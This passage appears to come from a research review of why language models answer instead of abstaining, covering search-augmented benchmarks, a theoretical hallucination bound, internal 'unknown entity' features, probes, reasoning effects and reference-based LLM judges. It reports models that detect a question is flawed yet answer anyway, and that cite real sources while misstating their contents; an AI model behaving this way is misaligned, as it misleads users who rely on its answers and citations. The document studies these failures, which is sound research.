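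The refined search lowered abstention for all 12 models. Few of the individual decreases are significant, and because all the models answered the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Still, the result fits the other comparisons, in which changes that help a system find answers also tend to make it less likely to abstain when there is none.

### Questions that no search can answer

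The current Minecraft wiki answers the copper armor question, but some questions have no answer on any page. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable in this sense. Some ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The answerable questions are similar in topic and length. Nine models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a tool that allowed up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

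Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper's summary gives these as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.) Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the mean falls only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Kimi-K2's abstention rate rose slightly. Search therefore made most of these models only slightly less willing to abstain.

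The prompt mattered more than the search tool. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models, all with search, that abstaining was a valid response, their mean abstention rose by ten points. An effect that large could easily hide or reverse the apparent effect of search in comparisons between studies with different prompts.

Additional searches helped little. As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from zero to 19, its accuracy jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven, while it abstained less and less often. A model can't tell from a failed search whether the answer is hard to find or doesn't exist, and these models tended to keep trying.

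*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 harder versions of such questions. Each is a chain of two to five steps, one of which can't be completed. One asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney. A model can work out that the competition is the Olympics, but nobody knows the 2050 host. Ten models from 2026 answered the questions with and without a search tool, which was limited to eight searches. They had no instruction to abstain, and a refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason.

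With search, the rate of correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models, and the mean fell from 33% to 23%. Models from 2024 are therefore not the only ones that become less cautious when given documents. But most of the lost refusals did not turn into false answers, as these five models show.

| | Correct refusals, without → with search | Answered despite the flaw | No reply before the search limit |
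|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% → 25.2% | 68.8% → 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% → 26.8% | 47.4% → 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% → 42.9% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% → 16.2% | 47.2% → 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% → 13.8% | 74.6% → 35.5% | 50.4% |

Only GPT-5.4 and one other model answered as though the flaw weren't there more often with search. Averaged over all ten models, such answers fell from 61% to 44%, but 31% of the runs used up their eight searches and ended without a reply. The test doesn't force a reply in these runs, but a commercial product probably would, and nobody knows how many of those replies would be honest. For the three models that nearly always finished, the rate of such answers changed little, ranging from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.5. The effect in the over-searching study is similarly small when Hermes3-3B is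 excluded.

A small net change can hide larger changes in both directions. With search, GPT-5.4 no longer refused in 36% of the cases where it had correctly refused from memory, but it corrected 10% of its other replies. These changes nearly cancel out because there were far more of the other replies.

The kind of flaw in the question also matters. All ten models did best with false premises, which a document can contradict, and worst with underspecified questions, which none correctly refused more than 11.6% of the time. One of these questions asks which criteria "we" had to meet "when we adopted the euro instead of the pound". Qwen3.5-397B took "we" to mean the United Kingdom, which never adopted the euro, and explained the criteria. It made the same mistake without search, but the retrieved pages on the euro made the question look better grounded than it was.

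### How a near match becomes an answer

A typical search returns its top few passages even when the best match is poor, so a model asked about something missing from the collection still gets the passages most similar to the question.

GPT-OSS 120B abstained after its first search about the Sulfur Cube, and confused it with the Magma Cube only when further searching brought up the Magma Cube's page. That page predates the Sulfur Cube, so it could not have linked the two creatures. But it described a creature with a similar name and clearly defined types, so the model only had to invent the link between them.

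The same thing happens in *HopRefusalBench*. One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. GPT-5.4 correctly identified Isaac Newton, and after its first search it had enough evidence to reject the question. But it continued for another 15,000 tokens and gave the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John. Another question has the false premise that the retired athlete Bo Jackson still plays for a team. Kimi-K2.5 identified the error when it answered from memory. With search, it found that Jackson is an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as being on the team, and answered the question.

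In all three cases, most of the individual facts are true and sourced, so a reader who checks only the citations may miss the invented connection. More evidence doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Even when the retrieved documents had already revealed the flaw in a question, the ten models searched further and answered anyway in 16% to 42% of cases.

To measure how much the mix of documents matters, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 16–20% of the time when all the documents for a question seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer, presumably because people write about what they know.

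This is a correlation, and the questions that attract such documents may also be the easiest to recognize as unanswerable. For example, a famous unsolved problem has pages explaining that it is unsolved, and models have learned this in training. When the team added ten artificial documents of this kind for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The searches may have ranked the added documents too low for the models to see them, so the experiment doesn't settle how strong the effect is.

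One of Thakur and colleagues' results complicates this explanation. Models abstained more often when the irrelevant opening scenes were removed from the Minecraft questions. If close matches were the main danger, models should have abstained less often, because the search could then concentrate on items similar to the missing one. The shorter questions may also have made the unfamiliar name stand out. The examples show that near matches can lead to substitution, but not how much of the fall in abstention they cause.

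### Web search and cited claims

Answering more often would be less of a problem if search also made the answers more reliable. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, each followed by two more in the same conversation. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A checker looked up each source, read the full text where it could, and tested whether the source existed and supported the claim. For programming, it checked whole replies for invented packages and functions.

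Averaged over the four fields, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. But search slightly raised GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

On the questions about research papers, search nearly eliminated one kind of error and left much of another.

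| | Source missing or wrong, without → with search | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

With search, the models usually cited a real paper but often misreported its contents. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. If a model can read only the title or abstract, it has related but insufficient text. In one example, a reply cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

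These figures don't show whether search made the models more or less willing to decline, because the main test scores only the claims and code they produce. Fan and colleagues measured abstention separately, with 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts. Models declined to answer more often when a painting or paper was invented than when it was real but little known.

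## Why do models answer when they lack the answer?

Models decline more readily when a painting is invented than when it is real but obscure, so something in them must respond to gaps in their knowledge. Yet they answer many questions when they lack the correct answer. Training may push them to produce plausible statements about facts they never learned. They may detect the gap and answer anyway. Or they may misread the question and answer a different one. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, rewarding a model for declining to answer won't help much if it can't detect the gap.

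### Errors from fitting text

Pretraining fits a language model to a huge body of text and produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if everything in the training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the model's own distribution. The judging test draws half its statements from the training text and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any base model can act as the judge by accepting a statement $x$ whenever $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$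 is the share of statements it misjudges and $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$ is the share of its own output that is false, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The derivation is short. Let $A$ be the set of statements that the judge accepts. The judge can wrongly reject valid statements or wrongly accept false ones, and each kind of statement makes up half the test, so

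$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} = \big(1 - p(A)\big) + \frac{|A \cap \mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

Every false statement in $A$ has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the last term is at most $\hat{p}(A \cap \mathcal{E})$. Define $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$. The first term is then at most $1 - \hat{p}(A) + \delta$, where $1 - \hat{p}(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to rejected statements, both false and valid. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding these bounds gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \leq \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}) + |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| + \delta$, which rearranges to the inequality above.

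A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term of the inequality is only about half a percentage point. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the wrong ones, so the judging error approaches 1/2 and the share of false output approaches 1.

The remaining term, $\delta$, measures calibration, which here means whether the model gives the accepted statements the same total probability as the training text does. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, because otherwise the model could fit the text better just by rescaling those probabilities.

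To estimate how often such gaps occur, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. They apply it to arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer that no pattern in the other answers can reveal. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

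$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). So if 20% of the birthday examples are one-offs, a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. "Roughly" matters here. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points and the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guarantee rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above $\text{sr}$, so for large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

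### What the bound leaves open

Few real questions are as arbitrary as birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Many facts fall between the two. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, apparently guessed some properties of new Minecraft items from how older ones work. The simple form of the bound doesn't apply to such questions.

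The calibration assumption is also open to challenge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) points out that the assumption forces a model to give some probability to facts it has never seen. The paper instead proposes limited memory as the cause and studies a closed world in which unseen facts play no role. It relates the problem to filters, which are data structures that save space by tolerating some mistakes about which items belong to a set. On this view, a model could make false statements even if its training text contained every fact, because it couldn't store them all exactly.

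Researchers also dispute whether this makes hallucination inevitable. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions about a calibrated model: it must hallucinate if facts missing from training are common enough, and its hallucination rate is then roughly the total probability of those facts. Neither applies to an uncalibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a terrible model of ordinary text. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise objects to an earlier impossibility proof, arguing that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable wrong answers by saying "I don't know".

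The theorem explains why a base model makes things up, but users talk to post-trained models, which could have learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to tests that reward guessing. *AbstentionBench* provides some evidence on this from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In the models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the early stages (imitating example replies, then learning from preferences between replies) made abstention more common in most situations. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, made it less common.

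This fits the incentive explanation, because such rewards usually give no credit for admitting ignorance. But incentives don't explain why abstention dropped sharply during the first stage, before any such rewards, when a question's background information lacked a detail. The team suspects that the example replies covered too few questions of this kind.

### Signs of a missing answer inside the model

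A model's internal state consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers can examine these activations for signs that the model has detected that it lacks the answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They examined the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities or almost exclusively on unknown ones. One responded to unknown names of all four types, including the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the altered film title "20 Angry Men". The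 "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training.

These features affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The added signal was about twice as strong as the model's normal activations, so these experiments show what the features can do when strongly amplified. Refusals also fell sharply when the team removed the model's ability to write to the "unknown" feature, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

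The feature also seems to interfere with recall. Certain parts of the network normally attend to the name in the question and extract facts about it. They attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces their attention even to known ones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has a related mechanism that makes it decline by default. Features that promote an "I can't answer" reply are active at the start of any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore answer incorrectly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The "familiar" features were weakly active, and artificially suppressing them made the model decline.

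That is a poor substitute for checking whether the model has the specific fact. It may also explain why "copper horse armor" is difficult, since every word in the name is familiar. However, nobody has looked for these features on the Minecraft questions.

### Do models err knowingly?

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that models detect gaps they don't report. They gave five reasoning models math problems with a defect, such as a missing number or an undefined operation. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of these problems. In the other cases, the models either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

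To look for unreported detection, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations $x$, multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training changes only the probe's weights $\theta$, not the language model. The probe can do little by itself, so its success indicates that the activations already contain the information in an accessible form. Liu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the models reasoned, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

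They also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The model replied "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the runs that had never finished, and in a notable share of the runs that had ended with an invented answer. Finally, they built a system that monitors the internal signal and steers the model toward abstaining when the signal appears.

| | Abstained on unanswerable problems, without → with the system | Solved answerable problems |
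|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, and the models lost at most about 2.5 points on the answerable problems. If they had no usable information about which problems were defective, they would have lost many more correct solutions by abstaining that much more often.

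"Knowingly" is still a strong word for this. When interrupted, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in runs that failed than in runs that ended in a correct abstention, so the signal that the problem was unanswerable was probably weaker in the failed runs. Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and most of the explanations were correct. But that request reveals that something is wrong, which makes the defect easier to find. The information was also missing from the prompt itself, where a careful reader could spot the gap, whereas a model that has never learned a fact has no such text to check.

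*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) found that a probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. The study tested 22 open-weight models on about 20,600 medical claims, each graded from "high" to "very low" by the strength of the evidence behind it. When asked for the grade, the typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. A linear probe on the same models' activations was right 47% of the time.

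There are several problems with reading this as a clear case of models failing to state what they have detected. Almost half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. AUROC is a fairer measure. With two groups, it is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached about 0.72. But a classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims, without any language model, reached 0.79, and adding the activations made it worse.

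The probes also failed when the grading system changed, scoring 0.52 when trained on two systems and tested on a third. Artificially strengthening the signal the probes had found affected how certain the models sounded no more than a random change did.

The probe had another advantage over the models. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of medical trials, and their grades reflected a ranking within that database, where even the top group counted only as "moderate". The probe learned this scheme from thousands of labeled examples, while the models saw at most eight. The models' wrong grades may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the scheme more than a failure to report what they had detected. Liu and colleagues' result is stronger because using their signal improved the models' behavior, but their probe also learned from artificially altered problems, which could contain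 traces of the editing.

### How well models can tell their errors from their knowledge

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can tell very well when they lack an answer. They argue that models without search have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that recognizing missing facts may be inherently difficult.

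Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

AUROC measures how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, such signals reach about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Ferrando and colleagues' best feature for predicting wrong answers in a small Gemma model reaches 0.73. Yona and colleagues simulated using signals of this quality to reduce a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by having it abstain.

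| Discrimination (AUROC) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | under 5% |

Suppose a model would answer 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly. If it can distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71, avoiding 20 wrong answers would mean withholding 39 correct ones. Few developers would accept that, so they release models that answer most questions. On this account, the main reason models rarely abstain is that they are bad at detecting when they should.

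Yona and colleagues also cite other evidence that models are poor at detecting their own errors. Probes for truth often fail on new kinds of data, and models make some errors with high internal confidence. Training models to confess to misbehavior has worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations, which would make sense if the model has no sign that it made an error.

The AUROC figures describe only the methods that people have tried, often on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so they don't prove a fixed limit, and a better method might extract more. The figures are also well above 0.5, which means models have some information about their own errors, but many replies don't reflect it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, although its "unknown" features distinguished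 known from unknown ones quite well.

### Answering a different question

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) proposes that models often fail to abstain because they misread the question. On this account, a model first forms its own interpretation of the user's question and then answers that interpretation. If the question lacks a detail, the model invents one. If the question rests on a false premise, the model accepts or changes the premise. If the answer depends on the user's opinion, the model answers as if asked about public opinion.

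Gourabathina and colleagues turned this idea into a method for detecting errors. The model answers with written reasoning, then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original: the similarity of their embeddings, a language model's judgment, and a tool for detecting unsupported content. If at least two show a mismatch, the model should abstain. The team tested the method with four models on nine datasets, measuring how often it correctly chose between answering and abstaining. It beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-OSS 120B, it chose correctly 76% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the best alternative.

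The account fits some of the errors in search tests well. GPT-OSS 120B answered a question about the Sulfur Cube as though it were about the Magma Cube, and GPT-5.4 replaced Isaac Newton with Olivia Newton-John. But the account doesn't fit plain confabulation. When Llama 3.3 70B claimed that copper horse armor provides 8 armor points, it answered the question the user had asked. Reconstructing the question from that reply would probably reproduce the original, so the method would miss the error.

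Good detection doesn't prove the proposed cause either. Confused reasoning may produce both a wrong answer and a poor reconstruction, even if the model understood the question at first. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not match what happens inside a model. Grading each wrong answer against the reconstructed question would test the cause more directly. If the model answered a different question, its answer should often be correct for that question. For instance, "three sizes" is correct for Magma Cubes, but "8 armor points" is wrong for copper, iron and golden horse armor.

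### What thinking changes

*AbstentionBench* found that fine-tuning models for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they started from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, the main subjects of such training, although s1.1 became more accurate on the answerable ones.

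Allowing more reasoning didn't reverse this. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on one set of math problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, which again suggests that models sometimes detect a problem and answer anyway.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because fine-tuning also changes a model's weights. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by switching thinking on and off in the same 13 models. On the unanswerable Minecraft questions without documents, thinking significantly lowered the correct abstention rate in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and didn't significantly raise it in any. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model.

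The lost abstentions most often became premise denials. In nine of the 13 models, thinking turned an admission of ignorance into a denial more often than the reverse. This is why the finding changes if denials count as abstentions. *AbstentionBench* already counts pointing out a problem with the question as abstention, so a shift toward denials can't explain the drop it found. The two tests therefore seem to have measured different effects. Training for reasoning made models give more definite answers, while thinking made them more likely to claim that an unfamiliar item doesn't exist.

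A premise denial suggests that the model detected something unfamiliar. It found no trace of copper horse armor in its memory and concluded that the item doesn't exist, when it could have concluded that the item might be new. Ferrando and colleagues' features may leave the same ambiguity, since they respond to both invented names and songs released after training. A model that detects only that something is unfamiliar has to infer why, and longer thinking gives it more opportunity to reach a firm but wrong conclusion.

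### What size and release date change

Larger models answer more accurately but don't seem to abstain more often when they lack the answer. Among the 20 open-weight models that Thakur and colleagues tested with retrieved passages, accuracy rose with total size (a rank correlation of +0.60, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The correct abstention rate had no significant association with size (−0.24) or, across all 27 models, with release date (−0.16). With so few models, both estimates are imprecise. The true correlation between size and correct abstention could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.25, so the results mainly rule out a strong improvement with size.

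*AbstentionBench* reached a similar conclusion with versions of Llama 3.1 that have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Average abstention hardly differed between them.

Averages may hide a difference between gaps in the prompt and gaps in the model's knowledge. On Liu and colleagues' math problems, where the gap is in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter models abstained more than smaller models of the same families. *AbstentionBench* found that more accurate models tended to abstain better on math problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. General ability seems to help a model notice gaps in the prompt, but helps much less with gaps in its own knowledge. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of models, none from 2026.

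### Telling inability from unwillingness

Whether a model abstains depends on how well its internal signal separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and on how strong that signal must be before the model declines. A model may fail to abstain because the signal separates the questions poorly, which is inability, or because the threshold for declining is too high, which is unwillingness. A single abstention rate doesn't show which is the cause, because a model with a good signal and a high threshold may decline as rarely as a model with hardly any signal.

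One way to separate the effect of the signal from that of the threshold is to change only the threshold, through a different instruction or penalty, and see which answers the model withholds or adds. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, its additional answers were right far less often than those it gave when it could decline, so its signal was fairly good. The additional refusals that Trust-Align 3B learned were poorly chosen, which suggests a weak signal that a lower threshold can't improve.

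Premise denials need a different experiment, such as warning the models in Thakur and colleagues' test that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. If the warning turned most denials into admissions of ignorance without making the models decline more of the answerable questions, they would have been detecting the gap in their knowledge but misinterpreting it. If it made them decline answerable and unanswerable questions equally, it would only have lowered their threshold for declining.

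Evidence from inside models needs stricter controls. A probe should outperform a classifier that sees only the wording of the question, it should still work on questions from another source, and changing the signal it finds should change how often the model abstains. Tayebi Arasteh's probes failed the first two checks, and changing their signal had no specific effect on how certain the models sounded. Ferrando and colleagues' features worked across four types of entity and did control refusals, but they track whether a name is familiar. To test whether a model can detect that it lacks a fact, researchers could ask it two questions about the same well-known person, one about a fact it has learned and one about a fact it hasn't. The name would be equally familiar in both questions, so any difference in the signal would have to come from the fact.

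## Can a grader judge truth without the reference answer?

Grading is fairly easy for an LLM judge that has a reference answer. If the reference for copper horse armor is 4 points and a model answers 8, the judge only has to compare the two numbers. Without the reference, the judge has to recall or find the correct number, and it may be no better at this than the model it is grading. In most systems in everyday use, the judge has no reference because nobody has written answers to the questions users will ask.

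What the judge can check depends on what it reads besides the question and the reply.

| The judge also reads | What it can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the reply agrees with the judge's own parametric knowledge | The judge lacks the fact or has it wrong |
| The documents the model was given | Whether the reply is faithful to them | The documents are false or don't cover the question |
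| Search results | Whether published sources support or contradict the reply | The search misses the right page, or the judge misreads it |
| The reference answer | Whether the reply matches it | The reference is wrong or out of date, or the judge doesn't follow it |

A judge can't tell a needless abstention from a justified one without the source documents, because the two read the same. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a RAG system was asked what it typically costs to build another story onto a house. The system retrieved three passages but replied that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply flagged no problem in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, the same judge identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

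A more expensive judge doesn't make up for this. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On a collection of claims with source texts, three judges of very different prices scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. But a source text only lets the judge test faithfulness. (The sufficiency rater from Joren and colleagues can do without a reference because it judges the context and not the answer.)

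### What a reference adds

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested whether model judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the team added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 replies. The team dropped the replies on which the graders reached no clear verdict, then had five of the models judge the rest as correct or incorrect.

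They measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which judge and humans agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows three of the judges, all from 2024.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
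|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. Giving it a human reference restored most of the lost agreement with the experts. The small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because kappa also depends on the share of graded replies that are correct, which is probably lower on the questions a judge got wrong.

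The reference helps because it is correct, and who wrote it matters less. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than writing one, but somebody does have to check. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or wrongly reasoned.

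Newer judges still benefit from a reference. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 reasoning problems, each with one correct and one incorrect model-written solution, so guessing would score 50%. Without the reference answer, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 93.8% to 80.2%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with the reference, well above Qwen3-235B without it. A judge can in principle work out the answers to these problems, but not the name of a harmonica player on a theme song, so the loss is probably larger for facts that models have to recall.

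Judges without a reference also tend to be lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts with responses and found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when seen alone. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong replies when the replies were their own. This gap was widest when the judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves.

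Even matching a reply to a reference takes some understanding. Yan and colleagues made a harder set from 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had split three to two. Given the reference, the best judges graded 87.9% of these correctly. Judges typically erred by rejecting a list of values because the order differed, or a formula because it wasn't simplified.

A reference can also mislead the judge when many different replies are acceptable. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge a news article raised its precision, but adding a correct summary of the article erased 82% of that gain. Presumably the judge treated harmless differences from the summary as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer, and most factuality tests consist of such questions.

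### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps a judge only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Each question had two references, the original and a swapped one, and two replies, one matching each reference. In each of the four combinations, the judge should accept the reply if it matches the supplied reference and reject it otherwise, even when that reference is false.

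Some swaps were plausible and others random. If the answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap is Joyce John II, who never played football. The table shows the accuracy of four judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: original → swapped reference | Plausible swap: original → swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
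| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The losses were largest when the reply matched the swapped reference. The judges rejected these replies even though they agreed with the reference, apparently because the judges knew a different answer. Two further results support this explanation. When the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken belief, the loss nearly vanished, so the judges could follow the procedure. Losses were also larger on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, about which models have less settled knowledge.

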